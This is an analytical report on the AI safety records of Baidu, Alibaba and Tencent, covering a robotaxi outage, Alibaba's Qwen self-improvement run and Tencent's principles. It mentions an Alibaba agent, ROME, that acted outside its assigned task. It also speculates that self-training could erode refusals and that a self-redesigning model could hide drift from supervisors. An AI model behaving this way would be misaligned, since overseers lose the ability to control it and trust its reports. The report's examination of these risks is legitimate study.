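A much bigger failure came on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about 80 to 100 robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan. According to an iFeng article from July, the robotaxis had lost contact with Baidu's cloud and fallen back on a "minimum risk strategy", which meant stopping where they were, and several cars behind couldn't stop in time and hit them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Another said the emergency button kept hanging up and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, iFeng reported in August. The police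 said the preliminary cause was a system failure and that nobody was hurt.

Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. Users could hail cars again in three districts in early August, but a month later Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. The cars had returned mainly to simpler suburban roads, another reason to ask which human drivers Baidu compares them with. In November local authorities were still describing road tests ahead of a phased return to commercial service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

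The outage was more or less what Li had worried about in Dubai, an incident that stops the service for months. His statistic, crashes per kilometre, misses this risk because it can look excellent until a hundred cars fail together. Human drivers may make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at once. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to cope on its own when its connection or remote help fails.

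### Why a driving record says little about language models

Driving safety is unusually easy to measure because driving has a natural unit, the kilometre, and a crash usually leaves damage that somebody reports. A language model has no such unit. Baidu could count the answers Ernie gives, but a million harmless recipes would not show whether the next user can get help with a poison, and Baidu may never find out if that user succeeds.

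Most people on the road are trying not to crash, but some users of a language model deliberately look for wording that gets past its safeguards, and others can copy whatever works. An average over ordinary use therefore misses the cases that matter most. Testers have to search for those cases rather than rely on a measure like kilometres driven.

Baidu could take its robotaxis off Wuhan's roads within a day because it controlled every car, but it can't withdraw an open model such as Ernie 5.5 Flash Base the same way. Some of its robotaxi practices would still be useful, such as starting in a small area and investigating failures. However, the unexplained outage suggests that Baidu doesn't always share what it learns.

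### A change of subject

Li's commercial concerns have lasted. In 2023 he was already complaining that the industry built too many models and too few applications, and his 2026 warning of a bubble is much the same complaint with higher stakes. He has worried about road safety even longer, since 2018. His talk of ethics and risk prevention is hard to find after June 2023, and though he had once wanted more regulation, he came to see it mainly as a source of delay.

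Li seems to have moved on to other subjects rather than decided that AI no longer needed such precautions. There's no sign that he retracted his earlier worries or argued that they were mistaken. His audiences also changed. He spoke about ethics to political advisers and about legal frameworks at an internet governance event, where people expect that sort of speech, and about profits to business leaders. He may never have been very worried, since he ranked stagnation above the risks of innovation in the same spring and summer that he called for risk prevention.

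## What is Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, and where does safety come into it?

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects AI to surpass people, partly by improving itself. He described how this would happen in a speech in September 2025, and a year later Alibaba announced that one of its Qwen models had handled part of its own training for more than a month. Wu is planning for AI that does nearly all the world's thinking, but he has said very little about how people would stay in control of it.

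### Three stages to superintelligence

Wu gave the 2025 speech on 24 September at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* includes a full English translation. Wu said that AGI, which he defined as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, now looked inevitable and would free people from 80% of routine work. He defined ASI as a system that goes beyond human cognition and can improve itself. He thinks it could create "super scientists" and bring breakthroughs in medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

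In the first of Wu's three stages, AI learns from humans. The internet had put almost all human knowledge into digital form, and models learned from that text to converse, answer questions and eventually reason in several steps. By 2025, Wu said, AI was approaching the best human performance in many subjects.

In the second stage, AI assists humans by acting. A person sets a goal, and the AI splits it into smaller tasks and carries them out with software or physical devices. Wu thought the world had reached this stage in 2025. Tool use made this possible by letting models operate other programs. Further progress depends on coding. The agents of 2025 mostly handled short, standard jobs, but Wu thinks an agent that writes and tests its own software could in theory solve problems of any complexity.

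Wu thinks the third stage, surpassing humans, needs two things. The first is raw data from the physical world, which AI mostly knows through people's summaries. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings, and said an AI with direct access to everything the cars record could design a far better one. The second is self-learning, in which models would build their own training systems, improve their own supply of data and redesign their own architecture. Each interaction would adjust the model's parameters slightly, and countless rounds of this would add up to an early form of ASI.

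The argument about raw data is the shakier of the two. Wu observed that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding, and attributed this to people having already put all the relevant knowledge into text. But a computer can also check many answers in mathematics and coding, so a model can learn these subjects by trial and error. If that is the real reason, a car company could feed an AI everything its cars record and still not get a better car, because the data wouldn't show which design buyers will prefer.

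Self-learning was a better prediction, since Alibaba was doing a version of it within a year. It would make safety testing harder. If every conversation changes the model, the version people use in December may behave differently from the one that passed its pre-launch assessment in June. Wu also wants models to run on all kinds of devices and update themselves there, which would leave testers with a huge number of slightly different models.

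### A more distant prospect at Wuzhen

Wu gave a shorter version of the speech on 7 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He described the same three stages, but now said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future", according to the edited transcript by zhangxinyue (2025), *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. Six weeks earlier he had said the path to ASI was becoming clearer. The two remarks are compatible, since the path could be both clear and long, and he gave no year for ASI in either speech.

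The audience may explain some of the difference. Wu spent much of the Wuzhen speech on the Chinese government's AI goals for 2035 and on how AI could help older people, children and people with disabilities. The transcript's only reference to safety is the word "secure" in his closing promise that Alibaba would fulfil its responsibility as a platform company and help build an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future.

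By the following September, Wu was no longer so cautious. He said that AI had advanced much faster over the past year than people had expected and that the technical path to ASI was gradually becoming clear, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026).

### What Alibaba plans to build

Alibaba gave sizes for its planned models at the next Apsara Conference, which opened on 22 September 2026. Qwen 4 was already in training, and the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to the company's press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). That would be about two to four times the size of its top model at the time, Qwen3.8-Max, which had 2.4 trillion, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). Wu wants the new models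 to handle longer and more complex tasks and to bring Alibaba closer to ASI.

In a month when some American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, Wu also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in mid-2026 and aims for more than 10 in 2027, according to ABC News. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Alibaba's target covers all the data centres its cloud business operates.

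叶 reports that Goldman Sachs put Alibaba's current capacity at about 5 to 6 gigawatts and expected it to add 1 or 2 gigawatts a year over the next several years. Six years at that pace would bring the total to between 11 and 18 gigawatts, so Alibaba would have to speed up later to reach 20. Citi raised its forecasts of Alibaba's capital spending to 823 billion yuan for 2027 to 2029 combined, and assumed that partners would share the cost of the expansion. In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan in AI, and it had spent half of that by the middle of 2026.

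The new target is easier to check than the old one. In 2025 Wu expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, but he didn't give the figure for 2022.

### Can anyone measure "machine thinking"?

Wu justified all this building with a forecast about "machine thinking". He said it amounted to less than 3% of human thinking today and would eventually reach 1,000 times the human total. That is growth of more than 33,000-fold (1,000 divided by 0.03), which fits Wu's own phrase, "at least tens of thousands of times", in Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He also forecast that machines would do 99.9% of all thinking, which follows from the same 1,000-to-1 ratio.

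Wu's favourite comparison is electricity, but machine thinking would have to grow more than seven times as much as electricity generation has since around 1900. According to 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, Wu said that the electricity the whole world generated in a year back then would now last two hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so generation has grown about 4,400-fold.

Alibaba's new data centres would supply only a small part of the increase. Going from 5 or 6 gigawatts to 20 is three- or fourfold growth. If all the world's data centres grew that much, each watt would still have to produce 8,000 to 10,000 times as much thinking to reach Wu's total. But Wu gave no date for reaching it, so it could come long after 2032. In 2025 he said that the number of tokens people used was doubling every two to three months. Growth of 33,000-fold takes about 15 doublings, so at that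 pace, which is unlikely to last, it would be complete between early 2029 and mid-2030, before Alibaba had finished its 20 gigawatts.

Thinking has no unit, but all of this assumes that it does. Tokens are the obvious candidate because companies already count them, but nobody knows how many tokens a person thinks in a day. If, for illustration, 8 billion people each think at 10 tokens a second for 16 hours a day, that comes to about 4,600 trillion tokens a day, and 3% of it is about 140 trillion. At one token a second, the same 140 trillion would be 30% of human thinking. Wu's starting figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone being able to show it.

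The columnist 画画 (2026) writes in *阿里的蒸汽机时代* that Wu has found a "horsepower" for machines. But horsepower measures work done, whereas a token count is more like a measure of the coal that goes into the engine. The essay describes Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of a coal mine and wasted about 99% of the energy in its fuel, so the amount of coal it burned was a very poor measure of its usefulness. Similarly, a model that takes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem hasn't done more useful thinking than one that takes 1,000.

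Tokens sold, electricity used and revenue are all measurable, but they can change at different rates. Qwen's Liu Dayiheng said that Qwen3.8-Max had raised revenue 8.5-fold and token use 12-fold in its first two months compared with the previous model, according to 网易's *抛出20GW野心，阿里要铺一张“AI超级电网”* (2026). Customers were therefore paying over a quarter less per token. This supports Wu's idea that thinking is becoming a cheap commodity, but it doesn't help estimate what share of the world's thinking Alibaba supplies.

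### How Qwen3.8-Max helped to train itself

The most important news for safety was that Alibaba had begun recursive self-improvement. Liu explained the process at the conference, and the fullest account is by 山竹 (2026), in *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻*:

1. Qwen3.8-Max read logs from internal testing and feedback from users, and looked for tasks that it did badly.
2. It set up a process for generating training data aimed at those weaknesses, and produced the data.
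3. It designed experiments to find out whether the data helped, starting with small models, which are much cheaper to train.
4. It diagnosed errors along the way.
5. Data that had worked on the small models went into the training of the full-size Max model.

To take an invented example, the logs might show that the model often confuses dates in long spreadsheets. It could write thousands of exercises about dates, train a small model on them and compare it with one that hadn't seen them. If the exercises helped, they would go into the next round of training for Max. Engineers at AI companies have long done this kind of work by hand.

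The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 cycles, or about one a day. A cycle that short probably didn't include retraining the full model, since Alibaba says in its press release that its cloud platform can finish a Qwen post-training run in "just five days". Most likely, the cycles were mainly experiments on small models, and Alibaba updated Max itself much less often.

This affects how recursive the process was. In the strongest version of recursive self-improvement, each improved model runs the next cycle, so the gains compound. If the same version of Qwen3.8-Max ran all 33, it was closer to a research assistant that helped build one better successor. That still counts as one step of recursive self-improvement, and more could follow.

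Alibaba's evidence of success is that the updated model's score from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rose from 40 to 45. The score combines several tests of ability. But Alibaba credits the gain to both the self-improvement run and other post-training techniques, and doesn't say how much came from each. To find out, it would need to compare the new model with one that had the same post-training without the automated data. A comparison with a month's work by human engineers would be even more interesting.

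Two other experiments had clearer results. In one, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash, to an Alibaba chip it had never encountered. Each running copy of Qwen3.8-Flash then produced answers 96% faster. In the other, Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than 60 hours on the design of a bus module, a part that carries data around a chip. It called chip-design software more than 10,000 times and shrank the module's area by 42% with no loss of performance.

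Speed and area are easy goals to improve because a computer can measure them after every attempt. The project is also close to what Wu described in 2025, since Qwen has now worked on its own data and on parts of the hardware and software it runs on. The accounts of the run don't mention Qwen redesigning its own architecture, which was the other item on Wu's list. The run also didn't depend much on raw data from the physical world, which Wu had treated as the other requirement for the third stage.

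### How did Alibaba supervise the run?

Alibaba calls the run "fully automated", and 李 writes that humans had "zero participation". Those phrases describe who did the work, but engineers could still have watched it, limited the model's network access and inspected the data before it went into Max, or they could have just looked at the results once a month. None of the accounts cited here covers how the run was supervised, how many cycles failed, how much computing power it used or whether anyone compared the model's safety before and after.

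That last omission matters because the process learned from user feedback. Users complain when a chatbot refuses a request, and some of those complaints are justified. But a system that looks for weaknesses in the feedback could treat refusals in general as a weakness, and write training data that makes the model refuse less. The model might then score higher on ability tests while its safeguards got worse. There is no evidence that this happened to Qwen3.8-Max, but the scores of 40 and 45 on an ability index can't rule it out.

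The standards committee TC260 had published its warning about recursive self-improvement only eight days before the conference. Zhejiang Daily's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) described the Qwen run as AI training itself and welcomed it as opening new possibilities for superintelligence. It didn't mention the committee's warning.

### What Wu has said about risk, control and human values

Wu's two Apsara speeches contain only a few remarks that relate even loosely to safety. The table lists those in the translation of the 2025 speech and in the published reports of the 2026 one.

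| Speech | Remark | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents act on "human-defined goals" | The second stage |
| 2025 | Self-learning models will correct their own biases | The third stage |
| 2025 | Reaching models only through a cloud interface doesn't protect privacy well enough | The case for running models on every device |
| 2025 | How will people coexist with ASI? "We are optimistic" | Closing section |
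| 2026 | AI needs to align with human culture, taste and values | Models for sound, images and video |
| 2026 | The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful people become | Closing section |
| 2026 | Machines should do the heavy work and leave people time, creativity and the enjoyment of beauty | Closing section |

Wu's remark about "human-defined goals" is the closest he came to a statement about control, but it was about the second stage. He didn't say who would set AI's goals in the third stage, when it surpasses people and changes itself. Most worries about losing control begin at this stage, because a model that redesigns itself could drift away from what people wanted, and a model more capable than its supervisors might be able to hide the change.

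Wu did at least ask how people would live with a greater intelligence, which is more than Robin Li has done in his best-known speeches. His answer was about productivity. Programmers could already give an instruction in the evening and find a finished system in the morning, he said, and one day everybody might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs working for them. That assumes ASI will do as it's told. (Even these few remarks vanish in the shorter translation by the writer afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, so English readers may have come across a version with no mention of the subject at all.)

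Wu made his 2026 remark about values while arguing that a clever brain isn't enough and that AI must also understand voices, pictures, expressions and gestures, as 李 reports. An AI that gets a joke or produces a tasteful picture is aligned with human culture in that sense, but it could still help someone commit a crime, so the remark is less promising for safety than it sounds.

Misuse is also missing, though the risk follows directly from Wu's forecast. He expects top-level thinking to become so cheap that every specialised field could have millions of AI scientists. His example was research into rare diseases, which gets little expert attention because the returns are uncertain, and that would be a wonderful use of the technology. But the study of dangerous pathogens is also a specialised field, and a shortage of experts is one reason biological weapons are now hard to build.

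Wu may have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to his beliefs. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised China's regulators in a speech, and the planned stock market listing of his financial company, Ant, collapsed. According to afraw, many Chinese technology founders then became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. But that explanation was weaker by September 2026, when an official committee had itself just raised the danger of self-improving AI.

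### Filters, a straying agent and open models

Alibaba does work on safety, some of it useful to other developers. In September 2025, the same month as Wu's speech, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that read a user's request or a chatbot's answer and label it safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label lets each service decide how strict to be. One version judges a whole text, while another checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, so the service can stop it partway through. The categories they check for include violence, crime, sexual content, self-harm, private data, copyright and politically sensitive topics.

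Most of that list is content and compliance risk, though it overlaps with frontier risk where a user wants instructions for making weapons or hacking. The safety section of the 2024 Qwen2 technical report had a similar emphasis, reporting tests on illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy. Anyone who runs Qwen on their own machines can also leave out the Qwen3Guard filter.

Filters help less with agents, which can do damage through a series of ordinary-looking commands. In December 2025, an Alibaba team reported that an agent called ROME had acted outside its assigned task during training. The team was right to publish this, since companies can easily keep such incidents to themselves. Its disclosure makes the lack of detail about the later Qwen run harder to excuse, because that model worked for a month with much more responsibility.

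Alibaba Cloud sells controls for this sort of problem. Its chief technology officer, Li Feifei (not the Stanford scientist of the same name), told the 2026 conference that companies using agents need security, control, trust and identity checks, 山竹 reports. A new product, AgentCore, lets customers monitor their agents and manage how the agents work with people. A year earlier, according to the consultancy Forrester, Alibaba had launched a system that gives machines their own identities so that a company can control what each one can access. These products are mainly for ordinary business security, but permissions and monitoring would also help to contain a model that was training itself. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it used these controls in the Qwen run.

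The company's open-weight strategy spreads both its models and their risks. Wu said in 2025 that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era and that open models would create far more value than closed ones, which is the opposite of what Robin Li was telling Baidu's staff a year before. The numbers have grown quickly:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Qwen models | More than 300 | More than 460 |
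| Downloads | More than 600 million | More than 3 billion |
| Models that others have built from them | More than 170,000 | More than 300,000 |

Alibaba could not test 300,000 adapted models. Most are probably harmless, since people usually adapt a model for a particular language or job. But openness looks riskier when combined with self-improvement. If an open model could run its own training experiments, anyone with enough chips could repeat the self-improvement process, with as much or as little supervision as they chose.

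Alibaba doesn't open all its models. In 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, through its cloud service and chat website but didn't release the weights. (Geopolitechs' introduction to the speech calls the model open source, which seems to be a mistake.) Alibaba can give away many of its models and still rent out the computers that run them, much as Google gives Android away and makes money from what people do with it.

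### Is this a forecast or a sales pitch?

The simplest reason to be cynical about Wu's forecast is that it always ends with a need for what Alibaba sells. In 2025 he called tokens the electricity of the future and predicted that the world might have room for only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms. In 2026 he used the history of electricity to argue that the power stations have to come first, because nobody in 1882 could have imagined most of what people would later plug in. This argument suits Alibaba, whose cloud platform is the power station in the analogy, because it lets Wu admit that the new era's defining products don't exist yet and still ask customers and investors to pay for the capacity now.

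He was even more direct on an earnings call in August 2026, telling analysts that every way of making money from AI depends on computing centres and that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building them, according to 叶. In the second quarter of 2026 Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services was about 48.4 billion yuan, while its capital spending was about 67.7 billion, according to Beijing Business Today's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). The newspaper also quoted Wang Chao, founder of the Wenyuan think tank, who doubted whether one company could manage models, chips and data centres at once.

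Products fell short of the vision in 2025, too. While travelling in China that summer, afraw saw a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other air conditioner.

But there are good reasons to think Wu means it. He is one of Alibaba's founders and has a reputation for avoiding publicity, and afraw describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Alibaba had sold plenty of computing power for years without mentioning superintelligence. Wu also told the Wuzhen audience that ASI was far off, which would have been odd if he only wanted to create urgency.

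The spending doesn't settle whether Alibaba is sincere about pursuing ASI, because data centres pay for themselves if customers rent them, whether or not ASI arrives. Demand is strong. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, said in August 2026 that almost none of its AI chips were idle. The self-improvement run is better evidence of sincerity, because Alibaba used its best model to pursue the step that Wu had said would lead to ASI. But the run also had a commercial use, since it produced a better model to sell.

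Wu probably believes the forecast and also finds it good for business. If he is sincere, it's strange that he says so little about controlling the superintelligence he expects to build. Alibaba needs to supervise its models just as carefully whether he is sincere or mostly selling the idea, because it is training larger models and letting them work on their successors.

Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, one of the main English-language newspapers reporting on Chinese technology. Geopolitechs, for example, cites the paper when describing Alibaba's progress in chips. Such reports aren't necessarily wrong, but Alibaba's ownership is a reason to look for a second source.

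Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, sounded much more practical at the same conference. In the press release, he talks about using AI in real settings to raise productivity across thousands of industries, and about "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation", whereas Wu told the audience that merely replacing existing work could never create a new era. Tsai's goals don't require superintelligence, and customers don't need to believe in it to buy any of the products Alibaba launched that week. The release quotes both executives at some length, and neither mentions a danger in those quotations.

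## Why does Tencent speak of responsibility more than of superintelligence?

Eddie Wu of Alibaba talks about superintelligence as something to build. Pony Ma, Tencent's co-founder and chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage "but could also inflict huge pain". Tencent calls its mission "Tech for Good", and it has a page of AI principles and a chapter on responsible AI in its annual sustainability report. But Tencent's chief AI scientist also wants to build AGI, and Ma told staff in January 2026 that the company had been too slow.

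### Which harms did Pony Ma have in mind?

Ma gives the warning in his preface to Tencent's second annual Sustainable Social Values Report. Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances* quotes the preface in English. The article is undated but almost certainly from August 2023, because it says China's internet regulator had finalised its AI rules "last month", and the regulator did so in July 2023.

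Ma doesn't name any harms in the quoted passage, saying only that the pain would come through "the process of radical change". Dao Insights connects this to the new rules on mental health, competition and national security, but that link is the outlet's own. A better clue is that in May 2023 Ma compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said such an opportunity came only every few hundred years, according to Li Dan's *Pony Ma* (2023). The Industrial Revolution made later generations richer but was hard on many of the people whose work it replaced, so Ma was probably thinking of lost jobs and social upheaval. The pain of change would be an odd way to describe a pandemic started with AI's help or a model that escapes human control.

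He answered that technology must be "people-centred" and that using it well takes broad consensus and cooperation. That is reasonable advice for managing job losses, but it doesn't commit Tencent to anything.

Dao Insights also writes that China's other technology leaders had kept quiet about the dangers of AI. This is a slight exaggeration, because Robin Li of Baidu had called for risk prevention in June 2023, though he never said anything as stark as "huge pain" in his best-known speeches.

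### "Tech for Good" and the ark

Ma had raised the subject five years earlier, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) reports that he asked whether AI would be known, controlled, available and reliable. According to *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018), the harms he named were already happening, with criminals using AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly and to target online fraud.

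Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy arm, turned the four questions into Tencent's first AI ethics framework. It calls for AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable (ARCC). Si pronounced this "ark" and compared it to Noah's. "Available" covers fairness and sharing the benefits widely, "reliable" covers testing, security and privacy, and "comprehensible" means explaining AI's decisions to the people they affect. "Controllable" covers frontier risk. In the institute's text, this includes ensuring that any future AGI or ASI "serves the interests of humanity". Tencent's framework mentioned superintelligence years before Wu's speech.

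It didn't treat superintelligence as a reason to slow down, however. An essay explaining ARCC, World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), insists that humans must always be in charge. It then adds that worries about AGI wiping out humanity shouldn't prevent people from pursuing new technology, as long as the benefits "substantially outweigh the potential risks". The essay gives no method for weighing a better search engine against a small chance of extinction. The institute's version is odder still, since it asks for benefits that outweigh the "controllable risks". Taken literally, this leaves out the uncontrollable ones, which are exactly what people who fear extinction worry about. (It may just be a clumsy translation.)

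The essay contains one good example of caution. Tencent drove its self-driving cars for more than 1,000 km on a closed site before it got a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. Safety testing matters more when someone outside the company can refuse approval afterwards.

The slogan "Tech for Good" dates from about the same time. Tencent probably adopted it as its vision and mission in 2019, though the company has written that it did so during a reorganisation in 2018. In a speech on 6 May 2019, Ma still only hoped that the phrase would become the vision and mission, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference* also gives 2019. Ma said in the May speech that people should use technology well, avoid misusing it, and make it solve the problems that its development creates.

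In 2019, Seng Yee Lau, a senior Tencent executive, told the Financial Times that the slogan came from the idea that good arises within the individual and isn't something governments enforce, according to WARC, a marketing publication.

Tencent's emphasis on responsibility soon became harder to explain without considering the government. In 2021, while Beijing was cracking down on large technology companies, Ma repeated the slogan in an audio speech and avoided mentioning the crackdown. Tencent published its first social-value report the following year, when it was under pressure over competition, data security and games, according to Iris Deng of the same newspaper. Responsibility was a politically safe subject for Tencent, and the slogan covered charity, rural development and basic science as well as AI.

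### What do the Responsible AI Principles promise?

Tencent formalised its current AI principles in 2025, according to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026). The full text, which is also on Tencent's website, has five short clauses.

| Clause | What Tencent promises | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI should always serve humanity | Nothing specific |
| 2 | To keep improving how it manages privacy, data security, fairness and misuse | Whether Tencent Cloud holds the ISO 42001 certificate it reports, which is for managing AI |
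| 3 | To identify and respond to risks in development, deployment and operation, with "safety red lines" | Very little without a list of the red lines |
| 4 | To tell users what its AI can and can't do | Notices and labels in its apps, and documents released with its models |
| 5 | To work with others on technical standards and responsible use | Published standards that name Tencent as a contributor |

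The third clause matters most because it covers a model's whole life, which is better than a single check at launch. A developer may discover a dangerous ability during training or a fault during the roll-out, and users may find a trick months later.

But neither the principles nor the annual report lists the red lines. A red line could be a kind of answer that a chatbot must never give, or an ability that no released model may have. The second kind would do far more to reduce frontier risk. Tencent could say, for instance, that it will not release any model that gives beginners usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Outside researchers could then test its models and object publicly if one gave such instructions. For now, Tencent could change a red line without anyone outside the company noticing.

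The fourth clause is the easiest to check. Anyone can open Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, and look for a warning about mistakes or a label on a generated picture. But Chinese rules already require labels on AI-generated content, so a label shows little more than that Tencent obeys the law. Telling users about a model's limits mainly protects people who might trust it too much. It doesn't stop users who want to cause harm, and they would welcome information about what the model can do.

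Tencent does not state in any clause when it would withhold a model. The third clause comes closest, but there Tencent says only that it will find hazards quickly and "handle them effectively". That could mean cancelling a release, or releasing the model and adding a filter the following week.

The new principles are also vaguer than ARCC. They don't mention AGI, ASI or human control, all of which ARCC covered when advanced AI was much further away. Tencent may regard ARCC as still in force, but the current page doesn't mention it.

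### The AI chapter in Tencent's annual report

Tencent has been listed in Hong Kong since 2004, and the stock exchange requires listed companies to report each year on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The fact that Tencent publishes such a report is therefore not evidence of unusual concern about AI. "Responsible AI" is one of 30 topics Tencent considered for the 2025 report, alongside subjects such as water management and money laundering.

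According to the AI chapter, Tencent's AI Technical Committee assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on evaluation and trustworthy AI. Its members are technical leads from the business groups, so they know the systems well but may also be reluctant to delay their own products. The chapter doesn't say whether the committee can stop a launch.

Before Tencent releases a model, its technical, security, operations and legal staff review it together. The stated aim is "full adherence to applicable regulatory requirements", a modest goal because those requirements barely address frontier risk. After the release, Tencent uses automated monitoring, checks samples manually and collects user complaints. Its staff also red-team its systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. A security gateway is meant to block data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides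 instructions in text that the model reads.

Tencent lists its safety research topics as value alignment, privacy, deepfake detection, the security of agents and the control of risky AI-generated content. Most of these are content and compliance risks, although work on alignment and agents could also help with frontier risk. Teams outside the policy staff take part in the research. The Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab, a Tencent security lab, wrote a report on the security and ethics of large models with the Tencent Research Institute and two university groups, according to ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Tencent has also helped draft international standards for testing the security of language models, and joined an industry convention on AI agents.

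The AI chapter looks weakest next to the cybersecurity chapter a few pages earlier. In the cybersecurity chapter, Tencent says its security teams must contain an intrusion within 30 minutes, and that it deals with critical software vulnerabilities within 2 hours and ordinary ones within 3 days. The AI chapter mentions "numerous" security drills but gives no deadlines, failure rates or count of launches that a review delayed. Similar commitments may be harder to make for AI, because nobody can say in advance how long it takes to fix a model that gives dangerous advice, but Tencent could at least report how many serious problems it found.

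One of the few numbers in the chapter is that Tencent uses AI in more than 700 product use cases. Ma gave the same figure a year earlier in his message in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024*. Either the total hardly grew in a year that Ma called a big one for AI, or Tencent did not update the figure.

An outside firm gave the 2025 report limited assurance, a lighter check than a full audit. This provides some protection against invented figures, but it isn't a safety test of Tencent's models.

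### Yao and Tong on the "long-term game"

On stage on 5 June 2026, Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong, asked Yao Shunyu whether the company was as slow as its critics said. Yao answered that AI was "a long-term game", and Tong called it a marathon. Yao said the second half of the game had barely begun and compared the moment to the 1970s, when the personal computer had just appeared.

In the same answer, Yao described people in Silicon Valley who expected AI to take everyone's job within a year or two and so wanted to make money quickly and retire. "That is one view," Yao said, according to Zheng and Liao in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*. "But our view is that AI is a long-term game."

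This is a weak argument about jobs, because AI companies could compete for decades and still put millions of people out of work in the first few years. The two men also described changes that could lead to job losses. Tong said that AI was writing the vast majority of Tencent's code that year, with engineers occasionally guiding and correcting it, and that teams of three to five people were building one of its agent products. He didn't say that anyone had lost a job. But if a handful of engineers can direct several coding agents, some companies will probably hire fewer engineers.

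Yao's forecasting record is another reason for doubt, and Yao was candid about it. In 2022 Yao connected a language model to Wikipedia and expected the technique to change things in 5 or 10 years, but it happened faster. Yao had also expected AI that could fix real software faults to be worth tens or hundreds of billions, and now put the figure in the trillions. Yao has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI and might be doing so again. Yao's doctoral thesis was about "digital automation", and Yao said on stage that "digital and physical automation" would have been a better name. So Yao's disagreement with Silicon Valley seems to be mostly about how soon AI will automate work.

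Yao's call for an AGI organisation most likely meant that Tencent should become one. Zheng and Liao report Yao as saying that China needs to develop an organisation dedicated to AGI, which sounds like a proposal for a national laboratory. But in Sinica Podcast's transcript, Yao was explaining the decision to join Tencent, and went on to say that Chinese developers did too little exploratory research and that "our organization" needed more of it. 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) also presents the remark as an answer about Tencent's opportunities. Yao didn't define AGI, and Zheng and Liao's definition, AI that can match or exceed people in nearly all areas, is their own.

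Tencent therefore has a large ambition of its own, though its leaders describe it less dramatically than Wu does his. Yao expects the future of AI to be diverse, with many new products and research directions, and said a world in which chatbots were the only super-apps would be "very bleak". Unlike Wu's forecast, which leads to ASI, Yao's doesn't depend on a single endpoint.

### Has Yao spoken about alignment or loss of control?

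Yao warned in November 2026 that AI will soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also bring a risk of bioweapons and new pandemics, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). This warning about misuse is more specific than any warning about a frontier risk in the best-known speeches of Robin Li or Eddie Wu. It is also awkward coming from the person in charge of a major model, because it invites people to ask what that model can do.

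Tencent said that it had removed the hacking capabilities of Hy4, its new flagship model, and that the model's biological capabilities were "well below high-risk thresholds". These statements are more useful than anything in the principles, but they need details.

Removing the ability to hack from a good coding model is difficult, because fixing a fault and exploiting it both start with finding it. Tencent could have left attack code out of the training data or trained the model to refuse requests for it. The difference matters because Tencent promised to release Hy4's weights, which would let other people retrain the model. Retraining can easily undo a refusal, but teaching a model something it never learned takes much more work.

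The remark about biology implies that Tencent has thresholds, but its published principles don't include any. The promised system card, which is to cover safety evaluations, would be the natural place to explain where the thresholds are, who set them, and what Tencent would do with a model that exceeded one.

Yao didn't discuss loss of control in the June conversation, where safety came up only in passing. The November warning was about what people might do with AI, and the report of it doesn't mention alignment or models that resist their operators. Yao may have talked about these elsewhere and, having worked on agents at OpenAI, probably has an opinion on whether agents follow instructions.

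### Harm, WeChat or a late start?

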